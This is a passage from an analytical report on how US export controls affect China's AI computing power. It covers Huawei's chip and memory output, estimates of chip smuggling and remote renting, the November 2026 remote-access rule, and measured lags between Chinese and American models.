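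China's HBM technology has advanced faster than its production volume. In December 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* (Zakaria, 2025) placed CXMT at HBM2, more than two generations behind the leaders, and said that reaching HBM3E would be a tremendous achievement. Less than a year later, CXMT had sent HBM3E samples to customers, though in tests the samples performed more like the previous generation, HBM3. But in November 2026, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) found that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. If so, even Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM may be too high.

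Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign HBM to run out in 2026. It projects that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make chips equivalent to about one million H100s in 2028, or around 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Smuggled memory and chips like the 950PR would add to that. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese HBM production grows quickly, so Nvidia's advantage in usable memory would fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But its advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9 times over the same period. As a result, HBM would matter less as a bottleneck and the speed of Huawei's chips would matter more.

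By 2030 the gap could be much smaller. In a rough calculation with optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents that year. That is at most about a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, but 14 to 20 times Huawei's output today.

### Huawei's faster roadmap

According to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* (2026), on 17 September 2026 Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of 2027. A second version, the 960PR, is due in the third quarter.

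If Huawei keeps to this date, some forecasts of its chips' speed will prove too low. McGuire expected no Huawei chip to outperform Nvidia's H200 before the end of 2027. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, a figure that appears to compare Nvidia's Rubin with the 950. Huawei says each generation has roughly double the compute of the one before, so a 960 on sale early in 2027 would cut that gap to about nine times.

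The earlier launch date is evidence about Huawei's chip design, but it is little help in estimating how many 960s Huawei can deliver in 2027. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960's dies with the same process as the 950's, so most of the extra speed has to come from putting more silicon into each package. That takes more dies per chip, and larger packages are harder to assemble without faults. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) notes that Huawei also admitted at the September event that supply can't keep up.

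### How many Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip

H100 equivalents are useful for adding up different chips, but they are based on rated speed, and how well one chip replaces another depends on the task. In a private talk with investors that leaked in July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly equated 16,000 Huawei chips with about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham compared Huawei's 950DT with Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra system, the GB300, chip for chip, and found this four-to-one ratio about right for inference but far too favourable to Huawei for training.

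It takes about two Huawei chips to match the Nvidia chip on memory, since the Nvidia chip holds roughly twice as much data and reads it about twice as fast. For inference it takes three to five, because inference speed depends heavily on memory, where Huawei is closest to Nvidia.

Frontier training is much harder on Huawei's chips, and the rate rises to eight to ten Huawei chips for one Nvidia chip. Training depends more on raw calculation, which the Nvidia chip does about five times as fast. The chips must also exchange results constantly, so one slow or faulty machine can hold up thousands of others. Huawei's software is also less mature. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

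The Straits Times reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. They match about 80,000 GB300 chips in memory, but are worth only about 32,000 to 53,000 for inference and 16,000 to 20,000 for frontier training. Someone could therefore quote the memory figure to make Huawei look strong, or the training figure to make it look weak. The inference figure is the relevant one because DeepSeek means to run its models there.

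Using weaker chips makes training slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 950DTs could do the main training run for a model on the scale of Kimi K3, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in about 49 days. The same number of GB300 chips could in theory do it in about five. The Chinese company Meituan says it has already trained a large model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, and Cunningham finds the claim technically plausible.

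Comparisons by price need updating too. Epoch AI assumed that a 950DT would cost about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, which would give the two chips equal memory bandwidth per dollar. At September's price of more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), the 950DT offers only a little more than half as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300. But most Chinese buyers can't legally get a B300, so they often have to choose between a Huawei chip and no chip.

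### Market share and volume

Huang has said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen to zero, and Huawei's Eric Xu says that Ascends now outsell Nvidia's chips there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Yet Huawei can't fill its orders. Market share doesn't reflect this shortage because it counts only the chips that buyers obtain.

As with self-sufficiency, Huawei's share can rise while total supply falls, even when Huawei's output is growing fast. If Chinese companies bought 800,000 Ascends and a million Nvidia chips one year, then 1.5 million Ascends and no Nvidia chips the next, Huawei's share would rise from 44 per cent to 100, but the country would get 300,000 fewer chips.

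Beijing's pressure on companies to buy Chinese chips can raise Huawei's share in the same way, without adding to its output. Prices and waiting times are a better guide to unmet demand. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, already buys from Huawei and Cambricon. This year it has also doubled its order from the much smaller Iluvatar CoreX to 100,000 chips, a source told Reuters, and Iluvatar has given up chips meant for its own use to help fill the order.

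## Estimating how much foreign computing power still reaches China

Huawei can't fill its orders, so Chinese companies still depend heavily on foreign computing power. They use chips bought before a rule took effect, chips bought under US licences, smuggled chips, and chips in other countries that they access remotely. Each route leaves different records, and the computing power from some routes is much easier to count than from others.

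| Route | Main records | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought before each rule | Chipmakers' accounts, customs data | Moderate: accounts give sales by region, not by chip or final user |
| Licensed sales | Licence data, chipmakers' accounts | Small for the government, larger for outsiders, who can't see individual licences |
| Smuggling | Indictments, press investigations, sellers' advertisements, trade statistics | Wide: the high estimate is more than five times the low one |
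| Remote access | Cloud companies' accounts, leaks and press reports about contracts | Very wide: no public register shows who rents what |

### Earlier purchases and licensed sales

A ban on new sales doesn't affect the H800s and H20s already in China, which keep working for years. Deadlines also encourage stockpiling, as when Samsung shipped millions of stacks of memory to China in December 2024.

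Epoch AI found evidence that nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, which it puts at about a quarter of what China had obtained from legal imports and its own factories. Those two sources had therefore supplied about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's 800,000 chips from 2025 would account for half of that if they were all 910Cs, so as a rough estimate, legal imports may have supplied no more than the other half.

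Licensed sales should be the easiest to count. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the H200 sales possible, and every sale needs a licence. But a licence only permits a company to ship, so the number of licensed chips can be far higher than the number that arrive.

### Smuggled chips

Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in 2025 that chip smuggling was "a fact", according to Quartz, though Jensen Huang has said there is no evidence of chips being diverted. Later cases support Kessler. In March 2026 US prosecutors brought an indictment over about $2.5 billion of servers. If a server with eight H100s costs $300,000, that sum would buy about 67,000 chips. The Department of Justice (2026) says 17 people have been charged in six smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These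 are accusations, and courts may find that fewer chips reached China than prosecutors allege.

Advertisements are weaker evidence. For CNAS, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claims implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, but Grunewald and Fist treated that figure as unreliable because sellers can exaggerate and several may advertise the same chips. In their paper, described in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), they also estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024.

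Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce a gap like this, because smugglers have reason to hide a shipment's destination from Malaysian customs. But trade figures between countries often disagree for innocent reasons, and not every server contains AI chips. The gap may include some of the servers in criminal cases, so adding it to the total from those cases could count them twice.

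Epoch AI provides the best available range. It estimates with 90 per cent confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Legal imports and Chinese factories supplied another 1.2 million, so smuggled chips would make up 19 per cent of China's compute at the low figure, 35 per cent at the median and 57 per cent at the high figure.

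The documented cases give a minimum estimate of smuggling because investigators and journalists find only part of the trade. If they have found half of it, 300,000 documented chips mean 600,000 smuggled ones. If they have found a fifth, the total is 1.5 million. Cases also take years to reach court, so the newest shipments are the most likely to be missing from the count. The number of prosecutions can rise because the government assigns more agents, even if smuggling is falling. The minimum could be slightly too high, since some allegations may prove false and some missing chips may have gone somewhere other than China.

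### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, is one of the best-known companies suspected of sending Nvidia chips to China, but the US government has not publicly shown that it did. The Department of Justice and the Commerce Department described their inquiry into Megaspeed in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened the inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The statement announced no charges and referred only to criminal conduct that "may have occurred".

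A week later BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its trade blacklist. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a significant risk of diversion but did not say that any had occurred. US officials disagree about whether Chinese intelligence recruited Alice Huang, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Proof that it did would still not show how many chips, if any, reached China.

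As a cloud company, Megaspeed could also have sold Chinese customers remote access to chips outside China. Any chips that stayed in Southeast Asia and served Chinese companies should be counted under remote access, not smuggling.

The blacklisting came 17 months after Nvidia cut Megaspeed off, and McGuire doubts that it will do much. In Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, McGuire notes that BIS left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods, even though TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. But according to the article, another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing matters for those chips, because BIS will now refuse Megaspeed licences by default.

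### Renting chips abroad

Renting grew because the rules appeared to allow it. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say whether this covered renting out the chips' computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Alibaba and ByteDance trained models on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to press reports that Senator Maria Cantwell cited in a letter to the Commerce Department.

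Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary is different, because the Chinese company then owns them. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that such sales had needed a licence all along. Quartz (2026) describes the concern that Chinese companies with operations in countries like Malaysia had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way without a licence.

By some estimates, rented chips supply about a fifth of the compute that Chinese technology companies use, a share that might reach a third. These shares are hard to check. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that American companies sold from 2022 to 2025 and estimates that about 9 million were available to rent. That is the most that customers worldwide could have rented, so it is little help in estimating how many chips Chinese companies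 rented.

The estimated shares are at least plausible. If smuggling matched the median estimate, China had about 1.9 million H100 equivalents at home at the end of 2025. Chinese companies would have needed to rent about 470,000 more for rented chips to make up a fifth of the total, or about 930,000 more for a third. Those amounts are roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the chips available to rent.

A company that lost a fifth of its compute would have 80 units left out of every 100. To replace the missing 20, it would have to increase its remaining supply by 25 per cent. Replacing a lost third requires growth of 50 per cent, because the lost third is half of what remains. In general, replacing a lost share s requires growth of s / (1 − s).

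Measured by rated speed, 470,000 H100 equivalents are a little over half of Huawei's expected 2026 output, and 930,000 are slightly more than all of it. But Huawei's customers already want those chips, and the chips are much worse substitutes for Nvidia's in training than in inference. A lab that trains on rented chips would therefore find them harder to replace than these comparisons suggest.

### The November 2026 rule

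The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will give Chinese companies a "significant volume" of computing power. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore counts. The rule also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

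The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, the measure BIS has used for chips since 2023. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this with about 750 H100s. Training the imaginary 500-billion-parameter model from the first section on that many chips would take about six years. But the model fits on seven H100s, so 750 could hold about a hundred copies of it to answer users.

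The limit therefore constrains training more than inference, which a company can split among several smaller sites. The limit also applies to the total across "linked" data centres, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and work as a whole. Sites that are not linked in this way may each stay below the limit.

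A data centre also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese companies above the limit after its chips have arrived. Centres that were already doing so before the rule came out have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get one. If they carry on without one, they risk being cut off from future exports. Shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old rules.

The rule also targets smuggling by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies' own data centres there are exempt if the exporters meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, probably because the rule restores older licence requirements for some countries. BIS says it may penalise countries that tolerate evasion,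 for example by restricting imports from them.

The limit on remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows. The exemption matters to companies like ByteDance, and it makes the limit harder to enforce because the same chips can be switched from running a recommender to running a language model.

### Early effects and doubts about enforcement

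Two weeks is too short to measure the rule's effect, especially since data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to obtain licences. Early evidence consists mostly of what people in the industry expect. Zhang Yi, who runs a Chinese technology research firm, told AFP that the restrictions would put acute short-term pressure on model training and data centre construction, according to The Korea Times. Jia Zijian, the founder of an education technology company, saw little effect on businesses that build applications with existing models. This is consistent with how the limit works, since few of those businesses train their own models.

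Chinese labs had begun moving some training to Chinese chips before the rule. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's for its next leading models. If these runs succeed, losing rented chips will hurt Chinese labs less. Neither company has yet shown how much more time and money training on Chinese chips takes.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. BIS also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now says that some of this renting has been illegal since 2023, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. A court could narrow the rule, though Congress could make that less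 likely by including limits on remote access in the defence bill.

BIS may also struggle to enforce a rule that it did not write. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government.

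In practice, it is hard to find out who uses the chips. A data centre may rent them to a company that rents them on to someone else, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not let operators see who their customers' customers are. BIS requires suppliers to do much of this checking. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information about its customers, the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping. This requirement gives large, established suppliers a strong reason to check, but it will do less to stop people already willing to smuggle.

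### When leakage would make the controls futile

Export controls can make chips scarcer, slower to arrive and more expensive in China even if some chips leak through. The leaks therefore don't prove that the controls are futile, though some critics argue that they do. If smugglers charge twice the normal price, a lab with a fixed budget gets half as many chips, even if it can find as many as it can afford. It may also have to do without the manufacturer's support and wait months to collect enough matching chips for a large training run.

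A legally rented chip undermined the controls more than a smuggled one, because renting offered large clusters openly and without a smuggler's markup. The claim that the controls are futile was therefore stronger before November 2026 than it will be if BIS can enforce the new rule.

Leakage would make the controls futile only if it supplied, at close to normal prices, nearly all of the gap between the compute China has without leakage and the compute Chinese companies would have bought freely. Nine-tenths of the gap is a reasonable threshold. Epoch AI's figures imply that the world had about 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If China would have had a fifth of them without the controls, its total would have been 4.4 million. Legal imports and Chinese factories supplied about 1.2 million, which leaves a gap of 3.2 million.

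| Case at the end of 2025 | Smuggled | Rented | Share of the gap filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low smuggling; renting supplies a fifth | 290,000 | 370,000 | 21% |
| Median smuggling; renting supplies a fifth | 660,000 | 470,000 | 35% |
| High smuggling; renting supplies a third | 1.6 million | 1.4 million | 94% |

In the median case the controls still had a large effect. In the high case the critics would be right about quantity, though smuggled chips would still have cost more. The answer also depends on the assumption that Chinese companies would have had a fifth of the world's compute without the controls. If they would have had only a tenth, because they have much less money than American companies, the gap would be 1 million and even the median leakage would exceed it.

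Prices suggest that leakage was not meeting China's demand for computing power in autumn 2026. Chinese companies were paying almost as much for a Huawei 950DT as buyers abroad paid for a much better Nvidia B300. Few Chinese companies would do so if they could easily smuggle or rent all the Nvidia chips they wanted at normal prices.

Leakage must also keep growing to have the same effect, because American production is growing fast. A fifth of the compute Nvidia is expected to produce in 2026 would be 4.6 million H100 equivalents. After subtracting Huawei's output, other sources would have to supply about 3.7 million that year, more than three times the median estimate for all chips smuggled and rented up to the end of 2025.

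## Testing the claim that efficient models make the limits irrelevant

Some argue that chips are not what limits Chinese AI, and that withholding them achieves little, because Chinese labs can build equally good models with far fewer of them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. In July 2026 Moonshot, a startup with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3. Only days earlier, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs had too little compute to reach the level of the best models anywhere. K3 then finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a widely watched ranking and cost 40 per cent less to use, according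 to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

Much of the excitement about DeepSeek came from the reported $5.576 million cost of training V3, the model from which it built R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek calculated this figure from 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. The figure covers one final training run, on 2,048 chips for about two months. DeepSeek said that it excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the further training that turned V3 into R1. The $2 rate is a rental price. Buying 2,048 chips would cost about $77 million, at $300,000 for a server with eight chips.

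Cunningham estimates that a large model's final training run may use a fifth or less of the compute needed to develop it. At that ratio, V3's final run took $5.6 million of chip time and its whole development would have taken at least $28 million. Comparing the $5.6 million with an American lab's yearly budget exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency, because the budget also pays for experiments, staff and failed runs.

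Still, V3 was efficient. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a sixth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and a version from March 2025 clearly outscored the GPT-4 of two years before. But DeepSeek used Nvidia H800s for both V3 and R1, as Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) note in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*. The two models show how much a good lab can do with a modest number of American chips, but they don't show that it could do the same without them.

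### LongCat and training on Chinese chips

Meituan's LongCat-2.0 model is a better test of whether labs can do without restricted chips. The Chinese food-delivery company says it trained the model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, with no Nvidia hardware, according to TechRadar's *Chinese DoorDash rival smashes open source record with 1.6 trillion parameter LLM*.

The usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each token needs an adjustment here. LongCat is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it consists of many specialised parts and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters in use, called active parameters, add to the calculation:

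training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the public description of the model, lists 1.6 trillion parameters, about 48 billion of them active for each token, and more than 35 trillion training tokens. Training therefore took about 6 × (48 × 10^9) × (35 × 10^12), or 1.0 × 10^25 operations. It would have taken about 33 times as many if every parameter had been active for every token. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out some of the work, such as deciding where to send each token.

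Meituan has not named the chip but said it had less memory than an H800. Cunningham infers that it was probably Huawei's Ascend 910B, an older chip than the 910C. If the chips reached 30 per cent of their rated speed and lost some time to faults, the run would have taken about 1.7 million chip-days, or 33 days on 50,000 chips. This fits Meituan's account of "millions of accelerator-days".

So a Chinese company can probably keep tens of thousands of Chinese-designed chips working together through a run three times the size of V3's. That is an advance on DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips. The run's efficiency is unknown because Meituan has not published how long it took, how fast the chips ran or how often they failed. Chinese factories also may not have made every part of the chips. If the chips were 910Bs, many may contain dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung, since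 Huawei obtained millions of both.

LongCat is also some way behind the most advanced models. Epoch AI's speculative estimate is that training GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25 operations, more than six times LongCat's total. In Meituan's own tests, LongCat slightly beats GPT-5.5 on one set of programming problems, but Cunningham reports that it performs closer to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, in outside tests.

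Kimi K3 probably took a little over twice as much compute as LongCat. Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 of Huawei's 950-generation chips, available for much of a year, could support developing a model that size. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 of the training version, the 950DT, in 2026. That would be enough for three to six such projects, but only if nobody used the chips to serve customers.

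### Turning a compute gap into a delay

A lab with a fifth of the leaders' compute has as much today as the leaders had at some earlier date. Its delay is the time in which the leaders' compute grew fivefold:

months of delay = 12 × ln(gap) / ln(yearly growth)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Until about 2025, the compute behind leading models grew roughly four- to fivefold a year. At 4.2-fold annual growth, a fivefold gap in compute means a delay of 12 × 1.61 / 1.44, or about 13 months.

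Labs also learn to get more out of each chip. Suppose efficiency improves threefold a year and Chinese labs learn the new methods as soon as American ones do. Effective compute then grows 4.2 × 3 = 12.6-fold a year. Chinese labs still have a fifth as much compute as American labs, but the delay falls to about 8 months because reproducing a given American model takes less compute each year.

Progress has probably sped up since those growth rates applied. Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that the best models gained 14 points a year after reasoning models appeared in late 2024. In July 2026, the blogger scaling01 calculated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's models were gaining 18 points a year, or 25 with the restricted Claude Mythos Preview included. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of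 effective compute, progress at Anthropic's pace is 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast as at 14 points a year, and every delay shrinks by the same factor.

| Assumed growth | Delay with a fivefold gap | Delay with a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Compute alone, 4.2-fold a year | 13 months | 19 months |
| Compute and efficiency, 12.6-fold a year | 8 months | 11 months |
| The same, at Anthropic's 2026 pace | 4 to 6 months | 6 to 8 months |

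The formula assumes that the gap stays constant, that both countries' labs spend the same share of their compute on training, and that only effective compute determines how good a model is. None of these assumptions is quite true. If the gap widens, for example, the delay grows.

The formula can also give a rough estimate of the delay the controls add. Rhodium Group's ratios for 2027 are 7 with renting from American clouds and 12 under strict controls. With growth of 12.6-fold a year, these mean delays of about 9 and 12 months, so the stricter policy would add about two and a half months, or one and a half to two at the faster pace. That is much less than the whole lag, but it could matter a great deal to someone who expects decisive AI systems within a few years.

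### How far behind Chinese models are

Most of the careful measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. In May 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro did about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older. In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the lab also known as Zhipu, was comparable to an American model six months older.

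CAISI assumes that a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability 1 / (1 + e^(d − a)), and finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. It then looks up when an American model first reached the Chinese model's ability. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a similar method.

| Source | Chinese models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
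| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, using the Epoch index | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, July 2026, using the Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Best at each date | 7 months, ranging from 4 to 14 |

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July that the leading Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were four to seven months behind, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Its estimate for most of 2025 had been six to ten months. The agreement between UK AISI and CAISI is useful because CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, published by The Decoder in May, raised that concern. It noted that CAISI's chart showed a widening gap, while the index from Artificial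 Analysis, an independent testing company, showed a steady one.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. In July, tests of AI agents and short programming tasks made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 was unusually good at those. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind on preliminary tests of hacking. K3 scored 32 per cent on 41 tasks about exploiting software flaws. The leading American models averaged 76 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

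The American lead appears to have grown in the autumn. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, which accounts for part of the apparent change since July. The article also cites an Epoch AI comparison that put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and says that Fable 5.2 has probably widened the gap. Its headline figure of "up to nine months" is a projection of how large the gap might become under tighter limits on chips and distillation.

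News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 per cent, citing Stanford's AI Index. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for an Anthropic model. Bloomberg Intelligence, which made that comparison, said it could mean the controls were losing their effect. But the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 3 points on a public mathematics test and by 34 on a programming test that CAISI keeps private.

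All these lags also depend on release dates. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview in February 2026, but few outsiders had it even after April. If American labs hold back their best models for longer than Chinese labs do, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

### Distillation, foreign chips and public tests

Even if the lag is six months, that would not show that Chinese labs had made chips unimportant, because they had help from American models and hardware. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. With growth of 12.6-fold a year, a tenfold gap should mean a lag of 11 months, while a lag of six and a half months corresponds to a gap of only about fourfold. The difference might be due to faster progress in 2026 or to distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers.

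Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can save a lab several times as much compute as it uses, though probably not ten times as much. Distillation also takes surprisingly little data. Researchers have used about 4 billion tokens to distill R1 into smaller models, and MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But a distilled model often does best on the kinds of tasks covered by its distillation data, and a lab that wants strong reasoning across many fields still has to do a lot of trial-and-error training itself.

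How much Chinese labs distil is disputed. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire says that all three leading American labs and the White House have accused China of distilling on a massive scale, and that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's model. The accusers have commercial and political reasons to make the charge, and several Chinese labs deny it. A model can also pick up another model's name from web text. Still, labs need little enough data for distillation that large gains from it are plausible.

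Distillation supports both sides of the argument over the controls. As long as it works, it shortens the lead that a given amount of compute provides, so chip controls alone protect less. But it also means that a cheap Chinese model may depend on an expensive American one, and a lab can't overtake the leading models just by copying them. Chinese labs will find out how much they depended on distillation as American companies make it harder, which Anthropic says it did in October.

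Many of the Chinese models that come close to the frontier also depend on foreign chips. According to Cunningham, DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Huawei chips did some of the training for DeepSeek's V4, but neither company has said which stage, and it may well have been the later, less demanding part. Blablová and Rahman expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they could get them, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Good models trained on smuggled, rented or older American chips are evidence of leakage and don't show much about what the same labs could do without it.

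Results on public tests can overstate a model's ability, because labs can train for the tests and choose which results to publish. On the tests DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with American models that were two months old. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included private ones, found a gap of eight months. Moonshot published 35 results for K3, of which 24 were from tests of vision or of work as an agent. None of the 35 covered hacking, biology or long documents.

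### Why better methods also help American labs

Most improvements in efficiency are available to American labs too. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, a lab with ten times the chips can use it to train a much better model. OpenAI can build small models as well. Its gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10^24 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, not much more than R1, and scored about the same.

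The claim that efficiency makes the limits irrelevant therefore depends on efficiency helping Chinese labs more than American ones. It might, if a shortage of chips pushes Chinese labs to work harder on efficiency. Jin and colleagues found that Chinese research shifted towards making models smaller and cheaper to run after the 2022 controls. But much of that work is public, and American labs read it. DeepSeek also publishes its methods, so American companies with more chips can apply them on a larger scale.

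Epoch AI doubts that labs short of compute come up with better methods faster. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, so having more of it helps them find improvements as well as use them. Some discoveries, including the transformer design behind today's language models, also bring larger gains in larger training runs. Copying a method is easier than discovering it, but a lab that learns a rival's method on the day of release still needs perhaps three months for a new training run, and the rival keeps improving during that time. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was access to advanced chips, not money.

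### Shortages in serving users

A lab that trains its model efficiently still needs chips to run it for users, and a popular model can need more chips than the lab has. DeepSeek rationed access after releasing R1, and in January 2026 Zhipu limited daily sales of its programming subscription after a surge of new users slowed the service at busy times. But American companies ration their models too, and a sudden rush of customers can overwhelm any startup. Shortages that last for months are better evidence than brief ones that chips are the constraint.

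DeepSeek's position in mid-2026 looks less desperate. Cunningham estimates that its paying customers were using 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day. The 16,000 Huawei chips it reportedly had could serve about 11 to 17 trillion a day running mostly the smaller V4 Flash model, or 3 to 5 trillion running the larger V4 Pro. The chips could therefore probably meet paid demand if most customers used the smaller model. But these figures leave out DeepSeek's free chatbot, and if DeepSeek can serve its users only by steering them to a weaker model, it is still short of chips.

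The November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad provide more direct evidence. Zhipu has postponed model releases because it has less access to advanced chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. Bloomberg reported at about the same time that data centres in Asia had spare capacity. If both reports are right, a Chinese lab delayed its models for lack of chips while chips abroad sat unused, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that compute no longer matters.

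### Cheap models that are good enough

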